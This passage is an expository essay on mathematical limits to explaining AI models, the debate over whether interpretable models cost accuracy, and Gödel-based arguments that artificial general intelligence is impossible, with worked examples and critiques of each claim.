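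A list of that length is always enough, but it may be much longer than necessary. Rao therefore adds a lower bound, claiming that for every model of this type, an explanation of *k* bits has a worst-case error of at least about *L* × 2^(−*k*/*d*). This is false for a model that always outputs 0.5, which a few bits explain exactly. He also says the bound confirms that the length must grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Even if the bound held, it would not show this, since it requires only about 332 bits for a hundred inputs when *L* = 1 and *δ* = 0.1, ignoring constants.

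A counting argument gives a stronger bound on the explanation's length. Suppose there are five cubes along each side, and the model has a small bump in the middle of each cube that rises or falls by 0.1. An explanation whose error is always below 0.1 must reveal which bumps rise and which fall. Describing most patterns takes about one bit per bump.

| Number of inputs | Entries in Rao's list | Bits that the hardest models need |
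|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | about 5 |
| 2 | 64 | about 25 |
| 10 | 1.1 × 10¹² | about 9.8 million |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10¹⁶⁹ | about 7.9 × 10⁶⁹ |

Explanations of some smooth models must grow exponentially with the number of inputs, though other smooth models can be explained in very few bits. Real inputs may also occupy only a small part of the input space. In Rao's example, data with 1,000 coordinates lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, so the number of entries grows with the tenth power of 1/*δ* instead of the thousandth.

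A local explanation only has to match the model near one input. Rao claims that its length grows no faster than the logarithm of *Lr*/*δ*, where *r* is the radius of the neighbourhood. He proves this only for a radius up to *δ*/*L* (0.1 in the example). Within that distance the output changes by at most 0.1, so a single number is enough. For a larger radius, he divides the neighbourhood into smaller regions and assumes a short program can return the right output for each. That program would have to store or compute the outputs, and the number of regions again grows exponentially with *d*.

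The single number is also a poor explanation. Suppose a mortgage applicant learns that her score is 0.7 and that anyone very similar to her scores between 0.6 and 0.8. That is short and accurate, but she can't tell from it what to change.

### Rao's trilemma for regulators

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error. If K(f) is more than a human can handle, every interpretable explanation differs from f on some input, so its worst-case error is at least the smallest possible difference between two distinct outputs.

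For a yes-or-no model, that difference is the largest possible error, even if the explanation is wrong about only one input in a trillion. For a model that outputs a continuous score, two outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the bound is zero. The bound doesn't depend on the model's complexity, although Rao writes that it exceeds any negligible threshold once the model is complex enough.

The trilemma can still hold for scores. If f outputs only 0 or 1 and g is always within 0.4 of it, rounding g gives f exactly, so g can't be much simpler than f. But Rao uses "unrestricted capability" to mean unrestricted complexity, which is a different property. A random table of a billion answers is extremely complex but useless, and a short program could play perfect chess if it had enough time.

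He suggests that some current rules may be contradictory, including Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because a person can interpret an output without a description of the system that is correct for every possible input. More usefully, he advises regulators that a rule demanding explanations should state how complex they may be and how much error they may contain.

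### An explanation that could reproduce the output

Rao's theorems apply even to a model that gets everything wrong. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, account for performance by proving that four conditions cannot all hold: the system operates in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is interpretable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

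Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the model gives output y for input x. Suzuki and Wang measure performance by −log₂ Q(y|x), where y is the correct output. This is 0 if Q(y|x) is 1, and 200 if Q(y|x) is 2⁻²⁰⁰. Such tiny probabilities are normal for long outputs. For example, a model that gives each of 200 successive words a probability of ½ gives the whole text a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰.

The complexity of the environment is C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that prints the right output when given the input. An explanation e is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can use it to compute the model's probabilities to any precision. This excludes arbitrary labels such as the letter "A", which may identify one system among several but doesn't let anyone work out what that system does.

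Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang replace it with shortness, which they consider necessary for it. If |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, at 7 bits per character, then

−log₂ Q(y|x) + 7|e| + 2 log₂(7|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + *c*

where *c* is a constant, normally negative, that is the same for all models, inputs and outputs. An averaged version holds for any mixture of inputs and outputs.

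The proof turns the explanation into part of a program that prints y. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" with probability ½, "no" with probability ¼, and "maybe" and "never" with probability ⅛ each. Anyone who knows these probabilities can assign the four answers the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111. Each code is −log₂ Q(y|x) bits long, so more likely answers have shorter codes. A similar method works for any list of probabilities and adds at most a few bits.

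A faithful explanation supplies the probabilities, so the explanation and the code for y are together enough to recover y. Adding a fixed decoder gives a program that prints y given x, and the shortest such program has C(y|x) bits, so this one has at least that many. The term 2 log₂(7|e| + 1) accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends, and *c* accounts for the decoder and the interpreter.

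Suppose the right output has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the model gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰. Ignoring *c*, the explanation and its end marker have to account for the other 800 bits. At 7 bits per character, with about 19 bits for the marker, the explanation needs at least 112 characters. That is about twenty words, which is easy to read. If the complexity is 1,000,000 bits and the probability is 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, explaining the model's response to a single input takes at least about 114,000 characters, or 20,000 words.

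But an output that complex would be at least 143,000 characters long. Printing a text verbatim takes about 7 bits per character, so C(y|x), in bits, can't be much more than 7 times the number of characters in the output. For a single input, the inequality therefore never requires an explanation much longer than the output, and someone who can read a chatbot's answer can read an explanation of that length too.

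### When does the inequality require a long explanation?

If the right output is a random sequence of 1,000 fair coin tosses, its complexity is about 1,000 bits. But even the best possible model can give it a probability of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the first term accounts for all of the complexity. "Each toss is equally likely to be heads or tails" is a complete explanation of that model.

Suzuki and Wang prove that an environment can be complex without being random. They take a long string that no short program can print and make it the only right output. A model that always gives this string performs perfectly, so the first term of the inequality is zero. Any faithful explanation must then be about as long as the string's shortest description, much as Legg's predictors must be about as complex as the sequences they can learn. The inequality rules out short faithful explanations when the right outputs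 are complicated but the model can still predict them.

The model in this proof outputs only one string, so a narrow system can satisfy the condition that the environment be complex. An environment can also be complex in ways that barely affect how well a model can perform. Suzuki and Wang describe one that differs from a simple pattern only by a tiny shift in probability between two outputs, one of which takes a very long description. An exact description of this environment is long, but a model with a short explanation performs almost as well as possible.

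Memorised facts are a more realistic source of complexity. Suppose a model has memorised the birthdays of a million people and gives each correct date a probability close to 1. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits to specify, since there are 365 possibilities and a person's name doesn't help predict the date. Suzuki and Wang define an AI system broadly enough that a list of a million names can count as one input and the list of their birthdays as one output. A faithful explanation of the whole model therefore needs about 8.5 million bits, or 1.2 million characters, which is the length of two or three novels.

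Skill at reasoning may add much less complexity. The best move in any chess position follows from the rules by exhaustive search, so a short program can print it, and C(y|x) is tiny. "It searches every line of play to the end and picks the best move" would be a completely faithful explanation of a perfect player. But nobody could use it to predict a move, because the search would take far too long. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't measure running time, which Suzuki and Wang acknowledge as a limitation.

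Nobody can calculate how much of a chatbot's skill is of each kind. Suzuki and Wang accept that there is little hope of computing the complexity of a real environment. They suppose it is high, since no program wrote good text until models became very large. That is reasonable evidence, but we would also expect it if short programs that write well exist and are very hard to find.

### Is shortness a fair stand-in for understanding?

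Suzuki and Wang assume that every interpretable explanation is short, so ruling out short explanations also rules out interpretable ones. They don't claim that every short explanation is clear, because their argument doesn't need it.

They support the premise with figures on reading and memory. A model's code and weights are a completely faithful explanation of it, and many companies publish both. But an adult who read English non-fiction day and night, at the average speed of 238 words a minute, would get through about 4 billion bits a year. A model with a billion weights of 16 bits each, which is small by current standards, would take that reader four years. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or about 233,000 bits.

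These figures show that nobody can understand a model by reading its weights, but the shortest faithful explanation might still be a small fraction of their length.

One objection to the premise is that a long explanation can be easy to follow if it is regular. Suzuki and Wang reply that any such explanation has a short equivalent, so their theorem rules it out as well. Their reply doesn't cover explanations that are long and irregular but well organised. For example, the model that stores a million birthdays could be explained by "it looks up the name in this list", followed by the list in alphabetical order. Nobody would read the whole list, but anyone could use it to predict the model's answer about any person. The explanation is arguably interpretable in the usual sense, as a dictionary or a railway timetable is.

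The length of a complete explanation also depends on what the reader already knows. "It computes compound interest" is a complete explanation for an accountant but not for a small child. The inequality counts this knowledge as part of the interpreter, and the more knowledge the interpreter contains, the more negative *c* becomes. An interpreter for a programming language is fairly small. But an interpreter that could turn any plain English explanation into exact probabilities would have to understand English, and the only programs that come close are large language models. The constant might then run to billions of bits, which would remove the requirement for a long explanation in every example above. To keep the constant small, the explanation has to be in something like code, which most people can't read.

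Shortness is an even worse measure for showing that a system is interpretable. The chess player and some of the five-state Turing machines in the Busy Beaver project have very short explanations that are useless in practice for predicting what they do. Yampolskiy quotes José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague, who objected that Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information something contains, not how hard it is to understand.

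Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, suggested measuring how long people spend inspecting a program, on the assumption that they take longer over programs they find hard. Researchers can test this measure on real readers. Yampolskiy himself proposes measuring the minimum intelligence needed to understand an algorithm. He predicts that people cannot understand any concept requiring an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score compares people with one another, and there is no established way to assign one to a concept.

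### What a partial explanation can offer

Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should explain only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. The alternative is to use a simpler model, even if it performs much worse. They do not establish how good an incomplete explanation can be.

Their inequality gives part of the answer. It also applies to any explanation that gives its own probabilities for every output, because such an explanation is itself a model, however badly it matches the original. In the example with 1,000,000 bits, a one-page explanation of 3,000 characters contains about 21,000 bits, so it can give the right output a probability of at most about 2⁻⁹⁷⁹⁰⁰⁰. The original model gives that output a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, so no one-page explanation can come close to reproducing the model's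 probabilities.

But a short explanation can be exactly true if it describes only some features of the outputs or covers only some inputs. "It replies in the language of the question" can be true of every answer a chatbot gives, even though it leaves the content of the answers open. The mortgage rule about debts covers only some applicants, but it gives the decision for every one of those.

Rao similarly proposes that regulators set requirements by purpose, stating for each one which inputs the explanation must cover, how much error is tolerable, and what form it may take. A bank's auditor might need a rule that covers all applicants and is right 99% of the time, while a refused applicant needs to know which changes would lead to approval.

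Feature attribution methods, a popular way to explain models, give each input feature a score for its contribution to an output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved limits on these methods in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (2024). Suzuki and Wang point out that those results don't cover explanations in general and don't involve the model's performance.

These scores can mislead. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, divides the difference between the model's output and its average output among the facts. Suppose, for example, that two banks score applicants on income alone, and that low, middle and high incomes are equally common.

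| Income | Bank A's score | Bank B's score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 90 |
| Middle | 60 | 60 |
| High | 90 | 0 |

Both banks have an average score of 50, so for an applicant with a middle income, SHAP attributes +10 to income at both banks. But earning more would raise her score to 90 at bank A and lower it to 0 at bank B. However she interprets the +10, she can do no better than guess at random whether earning more would help her. The +10 is correct as a comparison with the average, but she wanted to know what would happen if her income changed. Running the model again with a higher income would answer that directly.

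People can also test a partial explanation, even though nobody can compute the model's complexity. Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 past applications at random and finds that a simple rule gives the same decision as the network on all of them. If the rule disagreed with the network on more than about 0.05% of applications, the chance of finding no disagreement in the sample would be below 1%. The auditor can run this test without looking at the network's weights, but would have to repeat it if the network or the kinds of applicants changed.

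## Does interpretability cost performance in practice?

A developer can build a model simple enough to be its own explanation instead of trying to explain an opaque one. If the whole model is three rules, those rules are a completely faithful explanation of it. Suzuki and Wang warn that such a model may perform much worse, and researchers have long argued about whether it does. In this debate, "accuracy" has its everyday meaning, the share of answers that are right, rather than the meaning Panigrahy and Sharan give it.

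### Rudin's case against the trade-off

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz argue that the trade-off between predictive performance and interpretability is avoidable. Once developers specify where and why they will use a model, they argue, either some model does well on both counts or one option is clearly better. The usual view is that one has to choose between models that predict well but work in ways nobody can follow and models that people can follow but that predict less well. Grote and Buchholz report that many philosophers assume such trade-offs are inescapable.

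Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that models must trade accuracy for interpretability. She is mainly concerned with structured data, meaning tables whose columns have an obvious meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She argues that complicated models rarely beat simple ones by much on such data, and that courts and hospitals should therefore use the simple ones. She also points out that a well-known graph of the trade-off, from the American defence research agency DARPA, has no units on its axes and isn't based on data.

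Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On data from one Florida county, the two had similar rates of false alarms and missed cases. An algorithm called CORELS found the three rules by minimising the training error rate plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is one percentage point, a fourth rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one point to be included.

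COMPAS is a weak test of the trade-off, though. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that COMPAS's secrecy and 130 factors did not make it more accurate, but it is little evidence about complex learned models. Her credit-scoring example is a better test. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted defaults as well as the opaque ones, and one won a prize.

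Simple models can also do better in use than a test suggests. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing what was wrong with the data, and fixing it.

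Rudin explains why an accurate simple model should exist using the "Rashomon set", the set of all models whose accuracy is close to the best. When data are limited, many different models fit about equally well, and a large and varied set probably includes a simple one. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) uses the same idea to define the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which arises only when no model in the set is interpretable. Under that definition, whether a trade-off exists has to be checked for each task.

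### When the requirement helps and when it hurts

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) assume only that someone can say whether each model a learner might produce is interpretable, without defining the term. Requiring interpretability then means choosing the model with the fewest training errors from among the interpretable ones.

A model's error rate on new data has two parts. The approximation error is the error rate of the best model in the set the learner chooses from. The estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse model because the training data were limited. Restricting the set to interpretable models can never lower the approximation error, because the larger set already contained those models. But it can lower the estimation error, because a learner with fewer models to choose from is less likely to pick one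 that fits the training data well only by chance.

Suppose a factory wants to predict whether a part will fail inspection from ten yes-or-no facts about it, one of which is whether it is cracked. Assume the 1,024 possible combinations are equally common. In 973 of them, a part fails with probability 90% if it is cracked and 10% if it isn't. In the other 51, those two probabilities are swapped. The opaque learner keeps a table with a prediction for each combination, based on the majority outcome among the parts it has seen with that combination. The interpretable learner must base its prediction on a single fact, and with this much data it almost certainly settles on the crack.

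The best possible table is wrong 10% of the time because of the randomness in the parts. The crack rule is wrong 10% of the time in most combinations and 90% of the time in the other 51, for an average of 14%.

| Training examples per combination | Error rate of the table | Error rate of the crack rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 14.0% |
| 9 | 10.1% | 14.0% |

With one example per combination, a tenth of the table's entries are wrong, which lowers its score by eight points. Requiring interpretability then raises the factory's score by four points, but with nine examples per combination it lowers the score by almost four. The effect depends on the amount of data relative to how flexible the unrestricted model is. So the two camps can both have good evidence, if one works with small medical datasets and the other with much of the internet.

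Dziugaite and colleagues also describe how an interpretable model can be hard to find even when a perfect one exists. One example is a rule with three alternatives, such as "flag the payment if it is large and foreign, or new and at night, or the card is stolen". If a standard conjecture about computation is true, no fast method can always learn such a rule from examples and write it in that form.

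The problem becomes easy if the learner may output a longer rule. Every such rule is equivalent to a list of conditions that must all hold, each with three options, such as "large or new or stolen". The learner can start with every condition of this type and remove any that a flagged payment does not meet. For 20 facts and their opposites there are at most 40³ = 64,000 conditions, which a computer can check in moments. However, the remaining list may be far too long for anyone to read.

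### Ninety tables

INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* describes a study in which Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and her co-authors compared interpretable and opaque models on 90 tabular datasets, some real and some simulated, with yes-or-no outcomes. They trained each model on three quarters of the data and tested it on the rest. The interpretable models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions (weighted sums of the inputs), all limited to seven elements. The opaque models were neural networks, random forests, support vector machines, and any tree, list or regression with more than 50 elements.

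The best opaque model outscored the best interpretable one on 62 of the study's 90 datasets, or 69%, on a measure that balances false alarms against missed cases. The difference was usually small, but the opaque models won by a very large margin on a few datasets, and the interpretable models won easily on a few others. These results contradict an INSEAD Knowledge article about the study, which said that an interpretable model could be used on almost 70% of the datasets without sacrificing accuracy.

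Even the 69% may be slightly too favourable to the opaque models. Goethals and her co-authors chose the best model of each type by its score on the test data, which favours the type with more candidates. They had up to six opaque candidates and three interpretable ones.

The gap tended to be larger when no straight boundary separates the two outcomes. The researchers narrowed it slightly, on average, by training a small model to imitate an opaque model's predictions instead of training it on the original data. This may have helped because the opaque model filters out some of the noise.

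The strict limit of seven elements excludes some strong interpretable models. A generalised additive model gives each column of a table its own curve and adds the results, so a reader can see how each column affects the score. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that these models are competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones, but perform worse when the outcome depends mostly on how several columns combine.

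For example, suppose a staircase light has a switch at each end and is on when exactly one switch is up. No additive score can get all four combinations right, because if each switch alone raises the score past the threshold for "on", both together raise it further. The rule still fits in one short sentence, so the loss comes from the additive form, and a different interpretable form avoids it.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods with one another on 216 real tables. The best at predicting quantities were the Explainable Boosting Machine, a modern additive model, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula. They also found an "interpretability tax" in training time. Methods that explicitly search for a sparse model took significantly longer, as one might expect from the hardness result about three-part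 rules. Such a search can still be practical, since CORELS found the best possible rule list for Rudin's Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin proposes that any organisation introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. This seems like little work for the information it would provide. A bank might find that the opaque model is more accurate by half a percentage point, or by ten, and either result would help it decide whether to use that model.

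Fazelpour also argues that a less accurate model need not lead to worse decisions, because people and institutions act on its outputs. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the model would see the omission and could allow for it.

### Pictures and prose

Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that developers can still build some interpretability into them, as they have with prototype networks. To identify a bird, a prototype network compares parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs, perhaps matching the head to that of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from.

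But the prototype layer sits at the end of the network. The earlier layers, which turn pixels into the features it compares, are still an ordinary deep network. A person can see that the network matched two heads, but not why it rated them as similar. This partial explanation is useful, but it falls well short of making the whole model readable.

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) argue that the history of image recognition and language processing is evidence against Rudin's view. For decades, researchers in both fields designed features by hand, with poor results. Performance improved greatly once networks learned their own features. People recognise images and understand sentences easily, but have struggled to write explicit rules for doing so. Crook and colleagues conclude that some tasks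 probably depend on patterns too complex for any simple model, although they agree with Rudin that using complex models by default can do harm.

A small, readable model that wrote as well as a chatbot would settle the matter in Rudin's favour, but nobody has produced one. Researchers may have missed something in their decades of trying. Rudin's argument from the Rashomon set is also weaker for language models, because it relies on limited data leaving many models that perform about equally well, and language models train on enormous amounts of text.

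### Language models made mostly of zeros

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) measures the trade-off within language models. The researchers trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each unit then has only a few connections for a person to trace.

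To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. In one, the model has to close a quotation with the same mark that opened it, single or double. For each task, they removed as many units as they could, by freezing them at their average values, without letting the loss exceed 0.15. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 86%. The remaining units form a "circuit", and they counted a model as more interpretable if its circuits had fewer connections. They measured capability by how well the full model predicts Python code.

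The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Gao and colleagues eased this trade-off by making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, which improved both capability and interpretability.

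Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues have also struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

The circuits are easy to understand. The one for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a third component finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

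Another circuit handles lists inside lists, which need two closing brackets instead of one. The model detects opening brackets and averages the result over everything it has read so far. In a context of ten symbols, a plain list's single opening bracket gives an average of 0.1, and a nested list's two give 0.2. In a context of 100 symbols, the nested list's average is only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a plain one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake. The partial explanation helped people find a fault that they might not have thought to test for.

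The researchers interpreted only three circuits, each of which took about a day of a researcher's time. They warn that the number of connections is only a proxy for how well a person can understand a circuit, and that freezing units at their averages is an imperfect test of whether the circuit is faithful to the model.

Newer work examines individual weights instead of circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models. The paper also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. By that measure, 99.9% of the weights in the sparsest of Gao and colleagues' models would count as interpretable before any nonzero weight was explained, so the fraction among the nonzero weights is more informative.

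### Why the theorems survive either result

These experiments neither confirm nor refute the theorems on faithful explanations. Rudin's three rules are short, completely faithful and about as good as COMPAS. They don't contradict Suzuki and Wang's inequality, which requires a long explanation only when the right outputs are complicated and the model still predicts them well. If much of the variation in who gets arrested again can't be predicted from age and criminal record, no model can predict it well from them, and the inequality doesn't require a long explanation.

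The circuit for quotation marks isn't a counterexample to the theorems either, because it covers only one task and they concern the whole model. The comparisons on tabular data measure average performance on a sample, so they can't rule out the rare disagreements that Rao's theorem allows between a model and a simpler explanation.

The thousandfold increase in computing that sparse models need is also not evidence for the theorems, which limit only the length of an explanation. Much of the increase may come from current methods. Gao and colleagues report that their training leaves many units dead, and that software designed for sparse networks could make these models more efficient.

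Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, which is closer to what the theorems describe. Their circuits are weak evidence for this. The components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while those of the bracket circuit have 283, plus 1,217 for parts that the simplified description leaves out. But the circuit that tracks whether a variable holds text or a set, arguably a harder task, has only 100.

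## Do these theorems rule out artificial general intelligence?

A limit on short explanations restricts how briefly someone can describe a system, but it doesn't restrict what the system can do. Other theorems, about proof, computation and learning, have led several writers to conclude that no computer program could ever have general intelligence. Most of their arguments have the same form:

1. No algorithm does X correctly in every case.
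2. General intelligence requires X in every case, or people can do X.
3. Therefore no algorithm has general intelligence.

Turing proved that no algorithm can work out whether a program halts for every program. This would rule out artificial general intelligence only if general intelligence required that ability. It is hard to see why it would, and people can't do it either. For example, nobody has worked out whether certain six-state Turing machines halt. An argument of this kind therefore needs a task that people can do and algorithms can't, or a reason why a system that sometimes fails at the task isn't generally intelligent.

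### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas thought he had found such a task in Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he considers a machine that produces truths of arithmetic. The machine has a finite number of parts, so it has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation. We can write these down as the axioms and rules of a formal system, so everything the machine produces is a theorem of that system. If the system is consistent and includes enough arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence, which amounts to "this sentence has no proof in the system". The machine can never produce that sentence, but a person who follows Gödel's argument can see that it is true. Lucas concludes that no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

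Adding the missing sentence as an axiom doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas also considers a machine with a "Goedelizing operator", which adds Gödel sentences as axioms forever. A finite rule still generates all these axioms, so the result is another formal system with a sentence it can't prove. Random choices make no difference either, provided the machine chooses only among valid steps.

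In *Lucas Against Mechanism II* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis describes Lucas as ready to refute any sufficiently specific claim that he is a machine. The claim has to be specific because each machine has a different Gödel sentence, so Lucas can't use one sentence to refute every such claim.

Lucas accepts that machines may outdo people in nearly every respect, and that the question a given machine fails on may be trivial. A system can fail such a question and still count as AGI, so even a sound version of his argument wouldn't rule out AGI. It would only rule out a machine that can do everything a mind can.

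### What can a person see that the machine can't?

Turing had answered a similar argument in 1950. He wrote that someone who finds a question one machine cannot answer correctly has scored only a "petty triumph", because another machine may be able to answer it. Lucas replies that this is irrelevant because a mechanical model of the mind has to be one particular machine.

Turing also pointed out that people, like machines, give wrong answers. In a 1947 lecture, he had argued that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't required to be infallible. For example, a machine could answer that a program runs forever unless it has seen the program stop. It would make many mistakes, but its answer for each program would eventually be right and stay right. A system's Gödel sentence is equivalent to the claim that a certain search for a proof runs forever. If the system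 is consistent, the machine would therefore assert the Gödel sentence from the start and never withdraw it. However, the machine can't determine which of its current answers will later change.

Lucas discusses a related proposal by the logician Hartley Rogers, in which a machine adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas answers that such a machine still follows rules, so Gödel's method still applies to it. But the sentence that the method produces would have to be about which statements the machine accepts permanently. To see that this sentence was true, a person would need to know that those statements were correct.

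Putnam and Rogers raised a similar problem for the original argument. A person can prove only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the system can prove that too. To go further than the system, the person has to know that the system is consistent, and Lucas admits that there is no absolute proof of this.

Even experts can be wrong about consistency. In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published axioms that he hoped would support all of arithmetic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that they led to a contradiction. If Lucas's argument had existed in 1900, a supporter could have looked at Frege's system and "seen" that its Gödel sentence was true. But that sentence says it has no proof in the system, and an inconsistent system proves every sentence, so the Gödel sentence would have been false.

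People might also be inconsistent, in which case they could be inconsistent machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* collects Lucas's replies. He argues that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything at all. He also suggests that people may have to assume their own consistency in order to think. Neither reply is enough, because a machine can also correct its mistakes, and needing to assume something doesn't make it true. In *This Gödel is killing me* (2003), a reply to his critic Hutton, Lucas accepts that people may not be entitled to assert their own consistency, though he rejects Hutton's statistical reasons for saying so.

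In *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas, C. H. Whiteley wrote that Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". His best-known example, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, but only other people can consistently say so. Yet nobody would infer from this that Lucas's mind is different in kind from everyone else's.

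### Gödel's disjunction

In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are questions about whole numbers that no human mind could ever settle, or both.

To see why at least one must be true, suppose some machine proves exactly the arithmetical statements that people could prove given unlimited time, and that all of these are true. The machine's Gödel sentence is then true, but the machine can't prove it, so people can't either. They also can't refute it, because that would mean proving something false, so no human mind could settle the question.

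Gödel was inclined to believe that the mind surpasses machines, but he didn't claim to have proved it. To do so, he would have needed to show that people can in principle settle every question about whole numbers. Mathematicians' record offers little support for this, because they have been trying to settle Goldbach's conjecture since 1742 without success.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Benacerraf argued for a different pair of alternatives in 1967: either no formal system captures all of people's ability in arithmetic, or people can't understand the description of any system that does. In the second case, people could be machines but be unable to work out their own Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help them do so.

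### Penrose's version

The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also concludes that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it may take a revolution in physics.

The second book contains a new version of the argument. Suppose a mathematician trusts her own reasoning and believes that it is exactly the reasoning of some program F. She then trusts both F and the system F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F". So she concludes that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But she reached this conclusion by her own reasoning from the assumption that she is F, so F′ can reach it too. By Gödel's theorem, F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence if it is consistent. Penrose infers that she isn't F.

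The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that a reasoner's complete trust in herself is enough to cause a contradiction, whether or not she is a machine. Take the sentence "she will never accept this sentence". If she accepted it, it would be false. She is sure that she accepts nothing false, so she concludes that she will never accept it. That is what the sentence states, so she has now accepted it. Chalmers therefore rejects the assumption that she trusts herself completely. Wolfgang Schwarz, also a philosopher, similarly concludes from Löb's theorem that a mechanical mind can't consistently believe that its own mathematical beliefs are consistent, a result he calls highly counterintuitive.

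Penrose restricts his argument to statements that some computation never stops, which offers a way around Chalmers's objection. "She will never accept this sentence" isn't a statement about a computation unless she is a computer. If she trusts herself only about computations, the contradiction appears only when she also assumes that she is F. But this shows only that she can't consistently be sure both that her conclusions about computations are always true and that she is F. She could still be F without knowing it. A program that made both assumptions about itself would reach the same contradiction, so the contradiction doesn't show that she isn't a program.

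Penrose accepted that mathematicians make errors, but argued that mathematicians can correct them and that his argument concerns only the results they hold to be beyond doubt. To the objection that F might be too complicated for anyone to know, he replied that F must have come from somewhere. If robots learned their mathematics, he argued, they could know the rules by which they learned. From those rules, they could in principle list everything that robots would ever assert as beyond doubt, and then find the Gödel sentence of that list.

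Today's language models are a partial test of this reply. Their developers know their training code and all their weights, so in principle they can work out everything a model would ever assert. But nobody has good reason to believe that all of it is true, and some of it certainly isn't. The robots might likewise know exactly which program they were and still not know whether to trust it.

### Schlereth's "infinite choice barrier"

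In 2025, Max Schlereth announced a proof that AGI is impossible. He defines AGI as an algorithmic system that performs all cognitive tasks at or above human level, and he calls his theorem the infinite choice barrier. The theorem is that, for any program that always gives an answer and any ε above zero, there is some problem on which the distance between the program's answer and the best one is at least ε.

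His proof relies on Rice's theorem. Whether π stays within ε of the best answer on every problem is a semantic property, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. He infers that no program has it, but this doesn't follow. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes on every input, yet many programs do finish on every input. Rice's theorem limits our ability to check arbitrary programs, but it doesn't limit how good a particular program can be.

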